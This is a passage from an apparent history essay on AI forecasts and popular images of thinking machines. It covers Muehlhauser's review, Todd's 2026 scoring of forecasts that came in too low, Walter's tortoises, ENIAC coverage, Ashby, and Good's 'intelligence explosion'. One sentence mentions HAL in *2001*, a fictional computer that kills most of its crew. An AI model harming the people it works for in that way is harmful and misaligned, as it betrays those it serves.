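Luke Muehlhauser (2016) reached a similar conclusion in *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* He found that enthusiasm peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people often exaggerate it by repeating the same few quotations. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a near-term possibility, and the boom of the early 1980s was mainly in commercial programs for narrow tasks. He also found that about 70 per cent of the individual forecasts in a collection like Armstrong and Sotala's came from the first AI researchers, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, and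 people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Their agreement that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away is weaker evidence if many of them had been talking to each other.

### The opposite mistake

Forecasters have recently erred in the other direction. In "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it", Benjamin Todd (October 2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that most were too conservative. The public and superforecasters, people with excellent records on other subjects, were furthest off. AI experts came closer but still expected too little. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

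Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. Models had reached 94 per cent by September.

These forecasts are not directly comparable with Simon's or Minsky's, because they covered months rather than decades and concerned revenue and test scores, which are easier to define than human-level intelligence. A person could have underestimated every test score in Todd's review and still be too optimistic about a robot that can look after a house. But the review does undermine the simple rule of discounting whatever AI researchers predict, since applying it in 2025 would have made a person's forecasts less accurate.

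Todd found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Their position most resembles that of Simon and Newell, who were also too optimistic, by a wider margin, when they forecast the success of their own programs. The sceptics' record since 2025 and the enthusiasts' record before 1973 are both too short to show which group will be right about the next twenty years.

### Who remembered the machines

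The public probably did not get its idea of an electronic brain from the tortoises, because the headlines about ENIAC came nearly four years before the tortoises were first shown to the press. The newspaper that promised readers thinking toys for Christmas described them as "containing an electric brain", so it was probably using ENIAC's image to explain the tortoise. Coverage of ENIAC also drew on older images. One paper called it "a mathematical Frankenstein", and Martin compares the photographs of tiny people inside it to the 1927 film *Metropolis*.

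The tortoises may still have strengthened the idea, because visitors to the Festival of Britain in 1951 could watch a machine find its own way to a light, whereas people who read a headline had to take the computer's thinking on trust. No one seems to have asked those visitors what they expected afterwards, and by the time of Lee's survey they would have heard twelve years of other stories. A useful study would have compared people who saw the tortoises with similar people who did not.

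The tortoises also seem an unlikely source of experts' optimism. Turing was already thinking about machine intelligence in 1946, before Walter built his tortoises, when he wrote to Ashby suggesting that he simulate his ideas on a planned computer instead of building a special machine. Simon and Newell's confidence came largely from their own program for proving theorems in logic, which had found a shorter proof of at least one theorem than the one Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had published. Holland observes that most histories of robotics mention the tortoises only in passing, as "quaint period curiosities".

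Ashby had a clearer influence on research. In his 1958 paper on the perceptron, Rosenblatt cited Ashby as one of the few theorists who had considered how a network with many random connections could work reliably. But researchers could cite Ashby's theory without sharing his hopes for it, as Minsky's complaints about ultrastability show.

Good, a member of the Ratio Club, had the best-documented influence on later expectations. In his 1965 paper he argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted the passage in the 1993 essay that popularized the idea of a technological singularity, and writers on the risks of AI have quoted it ever since. Good and Minsky both advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). The film, in which the computer HAL talks, reads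 lips and kills most of the crew, must have reached far more people than any tortoise. Good had heard Ashby and Walter speak at the club, but his argument depends on machines designing machines, which neither the homeostat nor the tortoise could do.

Walter's remark that more cells would mean more tricks sounds like a forecast of modern AI, in which larger networks usually do better. Good came closer when he suggested that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably use a very large artificial neural network. Kaplan and his colleagues derived the modern rule about network size from measurements, without needing Walter's or Good's ideas.
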